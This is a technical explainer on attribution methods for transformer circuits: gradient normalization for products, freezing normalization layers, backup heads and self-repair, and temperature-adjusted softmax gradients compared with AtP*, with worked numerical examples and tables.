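A component may affect only one factor of a product. Suppose one component supplies the whole query of 12 and another supplies the whole key of 15. As with the AND function, removing either one lowers the product by 180, the same as removing both. Gradient times input gives each component 180, its individual effect. Halving gives each 90, which is a fair share of the joint drop but only half the drop from removing that component alone.

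Gradient norm assumes that both factors depend fully on whatever changes, which is true of the whole stream but not of every component in it. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is "too coarse a correction" when a component contributes more to the query than to the key.

Halving also underestimates the individual effect of a component that contributes equally to both factors, if it supplies a small part of each. For example, suppose a component supplies a tenth of both, 1.2 of the query and 1.5 of the key. Without it, the attention score is 10.8 × 13.5 = 145.8, a loss of 34.2. Gradient times input gives 36, which is slightly too high, but halving gives only 18. The double-counted amount is the product of the component's own two contributions, 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, and halving subtracts ten times that.

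| What the part supplies | Loss if it alone goes | Gradient times input | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query and whole key | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| Whole query only | 180 | 180 | 90 |
| Whole key only | 180 | 180 | 90 |
| A tenth of each | 34.2 | 36 | 18 |

The halved scores divide the joint loss better than Edin and colleagues' admission suggests. Multiplying out the query and the key gives one term for every pair of components, in which one supplies part of the query and the other part of the key. When every component's counterfactual is zero, the Shapley value splits each term equally between the two components, as does halving the gradient. This holds however unevenly a component contributes to the two factors. Ten components that each supply a tenth of both factors get 18 each, for a total of 180.

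Experiments on tokens show a similar difference between individual and joint effects. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older method that gives all the credit for an attention output to the values and none to the weights. On two sentiment datasets, CP-LRP's scores for the language model BERT correlated better with the effects of removing one token at a time. When Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively from the inputs to other models, AttnLRP did better. These results would fit the idea that equal division suits joint removals, but the comparison doesn't isolate the product rule, because CP-LRP also avoids backpropagating through softmax. You and colleagues consider softmax a separate source of AttnLRP's errors.

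Achtibat and colleagues' test on gated MLPs comes closer to isolating the rule. They started with AttnLRP's rules in attention and a rule in the MLPs that gave all the credit to the projection, then switched the MLPs to equal division. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the model's output when the least important tokens are removed first and its output when the most important are removed first, with a larger gap being better. For Llama 2 7B, the gap grew from 9.49 to 10.93 on Wikipedia text and from 2.09 to 2.50 on film reviews. Both rules keep the total credit constant, so the result favours giving the gate some credit, but the test does not compare equal division with the plain gradient. Edin and colleagues made that comparison and found that token scores are usually less faithful without gradient norm.

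### Several products in a row

Halving accumulates when a component reaches the output through several products. A value goes through one product inside its head, so its score is halved once. A query goes through two, because the attention score it helps produce becomes a weight that multiplies a value. Its score is therefore divided by 4. If the result is used as a value in a later head, the query's factor becomes 1/8. In general, a route through *n* products keeps 1/2^*n* of its plain gradient.

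Repeated halving no longer gives the Shapley value, even when every counterfactual is zero. You et al. show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a model multiplies 2 by 3 first and then multiplies the result by 4, halving gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Each input's Shapley value is 8 in both cases, and removing any one input lowers the output by 24. To see whether the order matters in a trained model, You et al. built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, so that the same function could be computed in either order. The scores from the two versions were not fully correlated.

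In a transformer, the skip connection also provides a route around each layer that avoids products and so keeps its full gradient. For example, suppose a stream starts at 1 and goes through two layers. Each layer multiplies the stream by a gate that equals 1 and comes from a separate component, then adds the product back, so the stream grows from 1 to 2 and then to 4. The starting value reaches the end by four routes: one through no products, two through one product and one through both. Each route contributes 1 to the plain gradient, for a total of 4. Halving the gradient at each product reduces the total to 1 + ½ + ½ + ¼ = 2.25.

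Now suppose another component adds 3 to the stream after the second layer, for a final output of 7. Its score is 3 with or without halving. The starting value scores 4 with the plain gradient, which ranks it above this component, but 2.25 with halving, which ranks it below. Halving therefore changes which component we keep first in a circuit, as well as the size of the scores.

Which order is better again depends on what else is removed. Removing only the starting value lowers the output by 4, and removing only the late component lowers it by 3, so the plain gradient ranks the individual effects correctly. If the two gates can also be removed, the Shapley value of the starting value is about 2.33, and the late component should rank first. The halved score of 2.25 is close to this but slightly too low, because repeated halving gives the route through both products a weight of ¼ instead of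 ⅓.

A component does not always receive too little total credit when its routes pass through many products. If each layer adds the stream's square to the stream, instead of the stream times a separate gate, the stream grows from 1 to 2 and then to 6. The plain gradient credits the starting value with 15, while halving the gradient at each product credits it with exactly 6, the final value. Each product halves the credit per route but also doubles the number of routes, since the stream supplies both factors. Depth reduces the total credit too much only for components that supply one factor at each step.

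Achtibat and colleagues' argument for a constant total supports halving at every product, but their Shapley proof covers only one product at a time. The example from You and colleagues covers products in a row but has no skip connection. Edin and colleagues' experiment removes gradient norm from all three kinds of product at once, so it measures the rule's net effect but doesn't show whether long routes get too little credit. To check this, one could group components by the number of products between them and the output, then compare their halved scores with the measured effects of joint removals in each group.

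## Normalization layers: when removing one part amplifies the rest

A normalization layer multiplies the residual stream by 1/σ, where σ is itself computed from the stream. Gradient times input counts the same change twice when a model multiplies a query by a key, but in a normalization layer the two terms of the gradient cancel, because a larger stream means a smaller 1/σ. The scores of everything that enters the layer therefore add up to zero.

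### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which divides a vector *x* of *d* entries by their root mean square:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *g* · *x*/σ, where σ = √((1/*d*) Σᵢ *xᵢ*² + ε)

The learned vector *g* rescales each entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, σ is the length of *x* divided by √*d*. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned vector at the end. Subtracting the mean makes σ the standard deviation of the entries. This subtraction is linear, so gradients capture its effect exactly, and only the division by σ causes attribution errors.

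### Why the scores cancel

Doubling every entry of *x* also doubles σ, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. Suppose *f*(*x*) is any result that depends on *x* only through the normalization layer. Ignoring ε, *f*(*cx*) = *f*(*x*) for every positive number *c*, so the derivative with respect to *c* is zero. At *c* = 1, the chain rule turns this into

Σᵢ *xᵢ* · ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* = 0

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores with zero as the counterfactual. Since *x* is the sum of the embedding and the component outputs, their scores also add up to zero.

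In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this that includes LayerNorm's ε. On the backward pass, only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total credit gets through the layer. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is about one part in 100,000. They call this relevance collapse, "relevance" being the LRP term for credit. Individual scores can still be large if the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. Credit can also bypass most normalization layers through the skip connection, but not the last one, which comes just before the logits.

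For example, suppose component A writes (3, 0) to the stream and component B writes (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), with length 5. For simplicity, let the layer divide by the length instead of the root mean square, and let the output *z* be the first coordinate of the result, 3/5 = 0.6. The gradient of *z* is 0.128 for the first coordinate of the sum and −0.096 for the second. A therefore scores 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and B scores 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384.

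These numbers follow from a general formula. If *z* = *w* · *x*/|*x*| for some fixed vector *w*, the score of a component that writes *uᵢ* is

score(*i*) = (*w* · *uᵢ*)/|*x*| − *z* · (*uᵢ* · *x*)/|*x*|²

The first term is the component's direct contribution at the current scale. The second subtracts a share of the whole output equal to the component's share of the stream's squared length, which is 9/25 for A and 16/25 for B. These shares always add up to one, so the subtracted amounts add up to *z* and cancel the sum of the direct contributions.

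Layernorm freeze, one of GIM's three corrections, treats σ as a constant on the backward pass, so only the first term remains. A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.

| Component | Direct contribution (frozen score) | Deduction for rescaling | Plain score | Loss if it alone goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, writes (3, 0) | 0.6 | −0.216 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| B, writes (0, 4) | 0 | −0.384 | −0.384 | −0.4 |

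Removing A leaves (0, 4), whose first coordinate is 0, so the output falls by exactly the frozen score of 0.6. Removing B leaves (3, 0), which the layer rescales to (1, 0), so the output rises by 0.4. The freeze misses this effect, while the plain gradient gets it almost right. But the plain gradient also gives A and B the same absolute score, so a method that ranks components by absolute value, as edge attribution patching does, doesn't distinguish the component that writes the answer from one that only increases the vector's length.

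The frozen score is exact for A because A supplies the whole first coordinate, so removing it leaves nothing there for a smaller σ to amplify. Suppose instead that three components each write (1, 0) in place of A. Removing one leaves (2, 4), and the output falls from 0.6 to 0.447, a loss of 0.153. The plain score of 0.128 is closer to this loss than the frozen score of 0.2. But the three individual losses add up to only 0.46, while removing all three components together lowers the output by 0.6. Normalization thus creates an OR pattern, and the frozen scores of 0.2 each divide the joint loss correctly.

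Integrated gradients doesn't help if its path starts at a stream of zeros. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the direction of the stream never changes, so the output is about 0.6 almost everywhere. It rises from 0 to that value very close to the origin, where the gradients are enormous. With ε = 0.00001 added to the squared length, A scores 3.31 and B scores −2.71. The scores sum to the correct 0.6, but a smaller ε would push both further from zero. EAP-IG largely avoids this problem because it blends the embeddings of two real prompts.

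### The origin of the freeze

The freeze comes from TransformerLRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed. It modifies gradient times input by treating σ as a constant in every LayerNorm and the attention weights as constants in every head. The forward pass stays the same, and the backward pass takes slightly less compute. With σ constant, LayerNorm is linear in the backward pass, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that a similar rule works for RMSNorm.

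Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on nine datasets, seven of text, one of handwritten digits and one of molecules. For text, they replaced every word with a placeholder, then restored the words from highest score to lowest. A good ranking quickly raises the probability of the correct class, so they averaged that probability over the restoration. On SST-2 film reviews, plain gradient times input reached 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only σ raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908.

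Freezing σ alone improved the result on all nine datasets, while freezing attention alone made it slightly worse on two. Normalization seems to have caused more of the plain gradient's errors than attention in these classifiers. The test restores many words together, which suits scores that divide a joint effect among them. Edin and colleagues also found that GIM's token scores are usually less faithful without freezing σ.

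### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Research on self-repair began when Wang and colleagues found the backup heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Researchers discovered the role of normalization only later.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. Using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a player is known for, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with values from other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely token,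 with σ held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and everything after it can respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also break later layers that depend on the missing output. McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top token also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

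The second response needs no backup component. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Researchers call the MLP's normal behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

### How much repair comes from normalization

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single attention heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They studied several Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B, most of them on a million tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as the part of the head's lost direct effect that does not appear as a drop in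 that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no component comes after them. In this model, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the last heads feed only into the final normalization. If *S* and *S′* are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

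Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S′*) · ΔDE

For component B in the example, *S* = 5, *S′* = 3 and ΔDE = 0, so the change is (5/3 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.4, as before. The first term matters because it multiplies the entire logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution. If the logit is 10, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2. If the ratio is 1.05 and the head contributes 0.3, removing the head raises the logit by about 0.19, even though the head's contribution was positive.

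The ratio tends to exceed 1 because a head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the sum. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, 99% with its average output, and 100% with zeros.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They call this figure directional. It covers only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the model repairs 0.6 of it, then 30% of the direct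 effect is 0.3, or half of the repair.

Erasure accounts for some of the remaining repair. In the last MLP, a few neurons account for much of the repair, and most of these normally lower the correct logit but lower it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

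Self-repair is also imperfect and noisy. Ablating a repaired head still lowers the logit a little on average. For the same head, though, the repair can be negligible on one token and exceed the original effect on another. Rushing and Nanda argue that imperfect repair helps circuit research, because a few components matter far more than the others and would stand out even with their effects reduced. Ablation is less reliable for components near the cutoff, since one may have more of its effect repaired than another.

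### Later evidence

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) helps separate repair by components from repair by rescaling. It looks for backup heads by removing a circuit's main heads and checking which others become more important. When it froze normalization during this search, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while other heads' apparent growth largely disappeared. The probability that a known backup would rank above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Backup heads therefore respond to more than a change of scale, and rescaling makes them harder to find.

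Some of what looks like a response to damage also happens in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. Scaling a layer's output up made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and scaling it down weakened the opposition. So an ablation would weaken a correction that was already there, as with erasure. But GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, doesn't show this pattern, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair.

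*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and found both kinds of response. Backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so. Freezing σ on the backward pass corrects for neither response, because both come from attention heads. Edin and colleagues identify another source of self-repair in the attention softmax.

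A more drastic experiment suggests that rescaling isn't the main reason gradients give poor estimates of the effects of single ablations. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them to work without it, with a small loss of accuracy. Without normalization, a component's direct contribution to the logits can be calculated exactly. But attribution patching, which applies gradient times input to internal components, did not become significantly more accurate. This doesn't contradict the gains that Ali and colleagues found, since they scored words instead of components and altered many words at once.

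### When one can ignore the rescaling

Freezing the scale σ is exact when σ has the same value in the actual and counterfactual runs, because the change in a normalization layer's output is then the difference between the two streams divided by σ, which is what the frozen scores add up to. Suppose the counterfactual for (3, 4) is (0, 5), which also has length 5. The output falls from 0.6 to 0. The frozen estimate of this change is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, whereas the plain gradient gives 3 × 0.128 + (−1) × (−0.096) = 0.48. Circuit experiments often take counterfactuals from a second prompt that differs by only a word or two, so the scales may well be similar. The scales are less certain to match for a partial circuit, which mixes outputs from both runs. If A keeps its actual value and only B changes, the stream is (3, 5), which has length 5.83 instead of 5.

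Zero ablation is a worse choice because it usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers either to avoid it or to freeze normalization during the ablation. If they freeze normalization, the experiment and the frozen score both leave out the change in normalization scale, so they can agree even if neither describes how the unfrozen model would behave.

Ignoring the final σ is also reasonable if the question is which token the model prefers. The final RMSNorm divides every logit by the same positive number, so σ can't change their order, but it does change the gaps between them and therefore how confident the model is. This argument covers only the last normalization layer, because earlier ones feed into attention and MLPs, which can respond to a change of scale in more complicated ways.

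Freezing σ can hide components that affect a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", found in several model families, which write mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Like component B, they act mainly by changing σ, which scales all the logits up or down together. With σ frozen at the final normalization, such a neuron's score is close to zero however much it affects the model's confidence.

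One way to find these components is to score them with and without the freeze and subtract one score from the other. For B, the difference is −0.384, close to the −0.4 that removing B would give. This takes one extra backward pass, and freezing only the final normalization isolates the effect that passes through it.

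## Attention: when several positions carry the same information

Softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so lowering the weight on one position raises the weights on others. If the other positions hold the same information, the head's output hardly changes. Suppose a film review uses the word "wonderful" twice, and a head copies the positive sentiment from both words to the final position. Lowering the attention score of the first "wonderful" shifts attention to the second, so the head still copies the same sentiment.

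Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It happens inside the attention head and affects gradients as well as ablations. Backup heads and normalization layers also hide the importance of a removed part, but they act after a head has written its output. Edin and colleagues designed temperature-adjusted softmax gradients (TSG), the last of GIM's three corrections, to deal with attention self-repair.

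### How the output depends on one attention score

Take one head at one position. It has an attention score *aₖ*, an attention weight *sₖ* and a value vector *vₖ* for every position *k* it may draw on, and its output *o* is the sum of the terms *sₖvₖ*. Let *gₖ* be the gradient of the model's output *z* with respect to the weight *sₖ*:

gₖ = ∂z/∂sₖ = (∂z/∂o) · vₖ

This is how much *z* would rise per unit of extra attention to position *k*. Two positions can have the same *g* even if their value vectors differ, as long as the difference has no effect on *z*.

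Now raise one score *aⱼ* by a tiny amount *h*. Its exponential grows by a factor of 1 + *h*, and the sum of all the exponentials grows by a factor of 1 + *sⱼh*. After the division, *sⱼ* has risen by *sⱼ*(1 − *sⱼ*)*h*, and every other weight *sₖ* has fallen by *sⱼsₖh*. Multiplying each change by its *g*, adding them up and dividing by *h* gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σ_{k≠j} sⱼsₖgₖ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

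The last step holds because 1 − *sⱼ* is the sum of the other weights. In the result, *g* appears only as differences between positions. If every position had the same *g*, how the head distributed its weights wouldn't matter, and every gradient would be zero.

The formula is easier to interpret as a product of two factors. Let *mⱼ* be the average of *g* over the other positions, weighted by the attention each one receives. Then

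∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) × (gⱼ − mⱼ)

The first factor measures how easily attention moves to or from position *j*, and it is close to zero when *sⱼ* is close to 0 or 1. The second measures how much *z* changes when attention moves. A gradient can therefore be small because the softmax is saturated, which shrinks the first factor, or because other positions carry the same information, which shrinks the second.

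### Proposition 3.1

Edin and colleagues prove that redundancy makes the gradient vanish. They pick a small threshold ε and consider the positions whose weights exceed it. Their Proposition 3.1 assumes that all these positions contribute about equally to the output per unit of attention. The gradient of the output with respect to each of their attention scores is then close to zero. In symbols:

If gₖ ≈ c for every k with sₖ > ε, then ∂z/∂aⱼ ≈ 0 for every j with sⱼ > ε.

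The proof splits the sum over *k* into two groups. For positions above the threshold, *gⱼ* − *gₖ* ≈ *c* − *c* = 0, so their terms are close to zero. The remaining positions have almost no weight, so their terms are small even if their values are very different.

One can make the approximation precise. Let δ be the largest difference in *g* among the positions above the threshold, *D* the largest difference in *g* between *j* and any position below it, and *r* the total weight of the positions below it. Then

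|∂z/∂aⱼ| ≤ sⱼ(δ + rD)

The bound depends on the total weight below the threshold, which can be large even when the threshold is low. In a long prompt, 1,000 positions with a weight of 0.0005 each would hold half of the attention. So the proof also requires the weights above the threshold to add up to almost one, which Edin and colleagues assume in their derivation.

Suppose the attention weights are (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), the values are (1, 1, 0), and *z* is the head's output, so each *g* equals the corresponding value. The output is 0.98. The first position's *g* differs only from the third's, so the gradient of *z* with respect to the first score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0098.

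Removing an attention score means lowering it until its weight is zero. If we remove the first score, the second weight rises to 0.49/0.51 = 0.961, and the output falls by only 0.019. If we remove both, all attention goes to the third position and the output falls by 0.98. The joint drop is about 25 times the sum of the two separate drops, so this is an extreme case of the OR pattern.

Additional copies make the effect even harder to detect. With weights (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01) and values (1, 1, 1, 0), removing one of the first three scores lowers the output by 0.005, and removing two lowers it by 0.019. The output falls to zero only when all three are removed.

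The values don't have this problem. In the first example, gradient times input with zero as the counterfactual assigns 0.49 to each of the two informative values, and their sum, 0.98, is the correct joint effect. The plain gradient therefore credits the information the head copies, but gives almost no credit to the queries and keys that determine where the head attends. A circuit based on these scores could include the components that supply the sentiment and omit those that direct attention to it.

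### How temperature-adjusted softmax gradients work

A softmax can have a temperature *T*, a number that divides every attention score before the exponential. Transformers normally use *T* = 1. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between scores and so makes the weights more equal. TSG uses a higher temperature on the backward pass only:

1. On the forward pass, the head computes its weights *s* with the ordinary softmax, so the model's output stays the same.
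2. On the backward pass, the software computes *gₖ* for every position as usual.
3. It then recomputes the softmax from the same scores at temperature *T*, which gives flatter weights *p*.
4. It uses *p* instead of *s* in the gradient formula, so the gradient for score *j* becomes pⱼ Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).
5. This gradient continues to the queries and keys. The gradient for the values still uses the actual weights *s*.

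Edin and colleagues use *T* = 2, which they chose from tests on tokens. At this temperature, *pₖ* is proportional to the square root of *sₖ*. The square roots of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.141, and dividing them by their sum gives weights of (0.454, 0.454, 0.092). The gradient of the first score is then 0.454 × 0.092 = 0.042, more than four times the plain gradient of 0.0098.

The increase comes from the third position, whose weight rose from 0.02 to 0.092. According to Edin and colleagues, TSG works because flattening the softmax brings more positions into the comparison, and the terms no longer cancel if some of those positions hold different information. If every position in the prompt holds the same information, TSG still gives a gradient of zero, which is correct because no attention score matters then.

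### The missing factor of 1/*T*

The true derivative of a softmax at temperature 2 would be half as large, 0.021 instead of 0.042, because the softmax takes *aⱼ*/2 as its input and the chain rule adds a factor of 1/*T*. Edin and colleagues' written algorithm specifies only that gradients are computed with the recomputed weights, so it is unclear whether to include this factor. The GIM package on PyPI, *gim-explain*, defaults to a temperature of 2, but its documentation doesn't mention the factor either.

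PyHealth, an open-source library for machine learning on health data, contains a separate implementation of GIM that leaves the factor out. According to a comment in its code, this matches the function in Edin and colleagues' repository, and TSG changes the point at which one evaluates the softmax's derivative. Without the factor, the value in the example is 0.042.

Integrated gradients (IG) gives a reason to prefer this version. If all attention scores were zero, the head would attend equally to every position. On the straight line from zero scores to the actual scores, the midpoint has scores of *a*/2, and the softmax there is the one TSG uses at *T* = 2. IG would average the gradient over the whole line, whereas TSG takes it at the midpoint, or at the fraction 1/*T* of the way for other temperatures. The match is exact only if *g* is the same everywhere on the line, because TSG keeps the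 *g* from the actual run.

A query of 1 and keys of (3.2, 3.2, 0) give the weights in the example. If we replace the query with 0, all three scores become 0, attention becomes uniform and the output falls from 0.98 to 0.667, a drop of 0.313. IG along the straight line between the two query values attributes exactly 0.313 to the query. The plain gradient attributes 2 × 3.2 × 0.0098 = 0.063, a fifth of the drop. TSG attributes 0.267, which is much closer, but with the factor of 1/*T* it would attribute 0.133.

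These numbers don't include GIM's gradient norm, which multiplies the gradients of queries and keys by 0.25 and those of values by 0.5. The PyPI package *gim-explain* lists the same default scales. With both TSG and gradient norm, the query's score is 0.267/4 = 0.067, almost the same as the uncorrected 0.063. With gradient norm alone, it would be 0.016. In this example, TSG mainly keeps gradient norm from further lowering a score that was already too low.

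### Properties that hold at every temperature

The gradients of a head's attention scores always sum to zero. Writing ḡ for the average of *g* with weights *p*, the gradient for score *j* is *pⱼ*(*gⱼ* − ḡ), and

Σⱼ pⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ) = ḡ − ḡ = 0

This holds for any weights that sum to one, so it holds with and without TSG. It reflects the fact that adding the same number to every attention score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. TSG can therefore increase the positive gradients only by making others more negative. In the example, the gradient of the third score falls from −0.0196 to −0.0833, which balances the two gains.

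The third position, which is uninformative, therefore has the largest absolute gradient, though removing its score would raise the output by only 0.02. Its gradient was already the largest before the correction, at twice the size of the others. This can matter for circuit methods that rank connections by absolute value, because the negative gradient reaches the components that write the third position's key.

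As the temperature rises, the recomputed weights approach 1/*n* for each of *n* positions, and the gradient approaches

(1/n) × (gⱼ − the plain average of g)

At this step, the actual attention weights no longer affect how a head divides credit among its scores. In the example, the first two scores would each have a gradient of 0.111, even if their weights were 0.98 and 0.001. The weights would still affect the values' gradients and the *g* that arrives from later layers. If TSG included the factor 1/*T*, the scores' gradients would instead approach zero.

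### Where the correction goes wrong

Even at *T* = 2, TSG's gradient depends on how many positions have almost no weight. Suppose we replace the third position with 200 positions that each have a weight of 0.0001 and a value of 0, so their total weight is still 0.02. The plain gradient of the first score is still 0.0098, and removing that score still lowers the output by 0.019. But taking the square root raises small weights by a larger factor, so the 200 positions together hold 59% of the flattened weight. TSG now gives the first score a gradient of 0.121 instead of 0.042.

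These weights result from a query of 1 and keys of 8.5 for the two informative positions and 0 for the rest. Replacing the query with 0 lowers the output by 0.97. The plain gradient gives an estimate of 0.17, and TSG gives 2.06 before gradient norm is applied. The temperature that was almost right for three positions gives about twice the true effect for 202 positions, so a single temperature for every head and prompt length can't be right in both cases.

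TSG can also lower a gradient. If a head gives half its attention to one informative position and divides the other half equally among 100 uninformative ones, TSG lowers the gradient of the informative position's score from 0.25 to 0.083. TSG can also change a gradient's sign. With weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and *g* = (1, 0, 4), the average *g* is 0.5. The first position's *g* is above that average, so its score has a positive gradient of 0.05. The flattened weights give the third position more attention, which raises the average to 1.04. The first position's *g* is then below average, and the gradient of its score becomes −0.007.

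Edin and colleagues present TSG as a correction for the OR pattern, but step 4 flattens the softmax of every head at every position without testing for redundancy.

### Saturation without redundancy

A gradient can be small even when no other position holds the same information. Suppose the attention weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the values are (1, 0, 0). The gradient of the output with respect to the first score is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Removing this score alone moves all the attention to the two uninformative positions, so the output falls from 0.98 to 0 with no self-repair. The gradient is small because the softmax is nearly flat at the actual scores, and its slope there is a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

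At temperature 2, the weights become (0.832, 0.084, 0.084) and the gradient becomes 0.140, about seven times the plain gradient. This increase is larger than in the redundant example.

| First attention score | Redundant: weights (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), values (1, 1, 0) | Saturated: weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), values (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| How easily attention moves, plain and TSG | 0.250 and 0.248 | 0.020 and 0.140 |
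| How much *z* changes when it moves, plain and TSG | 0.039 and 0.168 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient, plain and TSG | 0.0098 and 0.042 | 0.0196 and 0.140 |
| Loss if this score alone goes | 0.019 | 0.98 |

The first two rows are the two factors of the gradient. In the redundant head, TSG leaves the first factor almost unchanged and raises the second, because TSG compares the first position with a mixture that contains less of that position's copy. In the saturated head, TSG raises only the first factor.

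The increase in the saturated head does make the estimate more accurate. With a query of 1 and keys of (4.585, 0, 0), replacing the query with 0 lowers the output by 0.647. The plain gradient estimates 0.090 and TSG estimates 0.641. But here TSG corrects a different error, which also affects estimates for single scores.

This makes it hard to tell whether TSG makes attribution scores more faithful in practice because of redundancy, saturation or both. An experiment that only switches TSG on and off can't separate them. In an earlier version of their paper, Edin and colleagues accept that they can't show that stronger gradients during self-repair cause the gain in faithfulness, since changing the temperature affects backpropagation in other ways. One could test these explanations by applying TSG only to heads whose important positions have similar *g*, and then only to heads with one dominant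 weight.

### Computing a large change exactly

Kramár and colleagues handle saturation differently in *AtP\**. They save the queries and keys from the counterfactual run. To score a query or key, they substitute its counterfactual version, recompute the softmax, and multiply the change in each attention weight by its *g*. This computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens after the attention weights.

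When a single attention score changes, the new weights follow directly from the old ones. If *aⱼ* changes by Δ, then

s′ⱼ = sⱼe^Δ / (1 − sⱼ + sⱼe^Δ)

and the other weights keep their proportions to one another as they share what is left. The estimated change in *z* is

(s′ⱼ − sⱼ) × (gⱼ − mⱼ)

This replaces the plain gradient's estimate of how much attention moves with the actual movement, and leaves the second factor unchanged. In the saturated example, lowering *sⱼ* from 0.98 to 0 gives a loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, which is correct. In the redundant example, the result is 0.49 × 0.039 = 0.019, which is correct only as the effect of removing one score while its copy stays in place.

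A query enters all of a position's attention scores, while each key enters only one of them. So *AtP\** captures the joint change when it replaces a query but not when it replaces two keys one after the other. The redundant example shows the difference, again with a query of 1 and keys of (3.2, 3.2, 0):

| What becomes zero | Actual loss | Plain gradient | TSG | *AtP\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.267 | 0.313 |
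| The first key alone | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.133 | 0.018 |
| Both matching keys, with their scores added | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.267 | 0.035 |

*AtP\** is exact in the first two rows because the output here depends linearly on the attention weights. In a real model, later layers would add some error. TSG is close to the loss from removing the query or both keys, but it is more than seven times too high for one key alone. The loss is 0.018 from removing either key and 0.313 from removing both, so no method that gives each key a fixed score can be right in both of the last two rows.

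*AtP\** corrects the scores of the queries and keys themselves, whereas TSG changes the gradient that travels back through them, so it also changes the scores of every earlier component and every token. TSG doesn't require the counterfactual query or key that will replace the actual one. This is convenient, but it also means TSG can't adapt to the size of the change.

### How often attention repairs itself

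To find cases of attention self-repair in trained models, Edin and colleagues look at attention vectors, the full set of weights that one head computes for one position. They keep a vector if it passes three tests:

1. At least one of its weights is in the top 1% for importance across the whole model, where importance is *gⱼsⱼ*.
2. At least two of its weights exceed 0.01.
3. The positions with weights above 0.01 have similar *g*. Specifically, the standard deviation of *g* divided by its mean must be below 0.1.

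The second test requires a possible replacement for the removed position, and the third checks the assumption of Proposition 3.1. This search found 65 to 1,200 cases per input.

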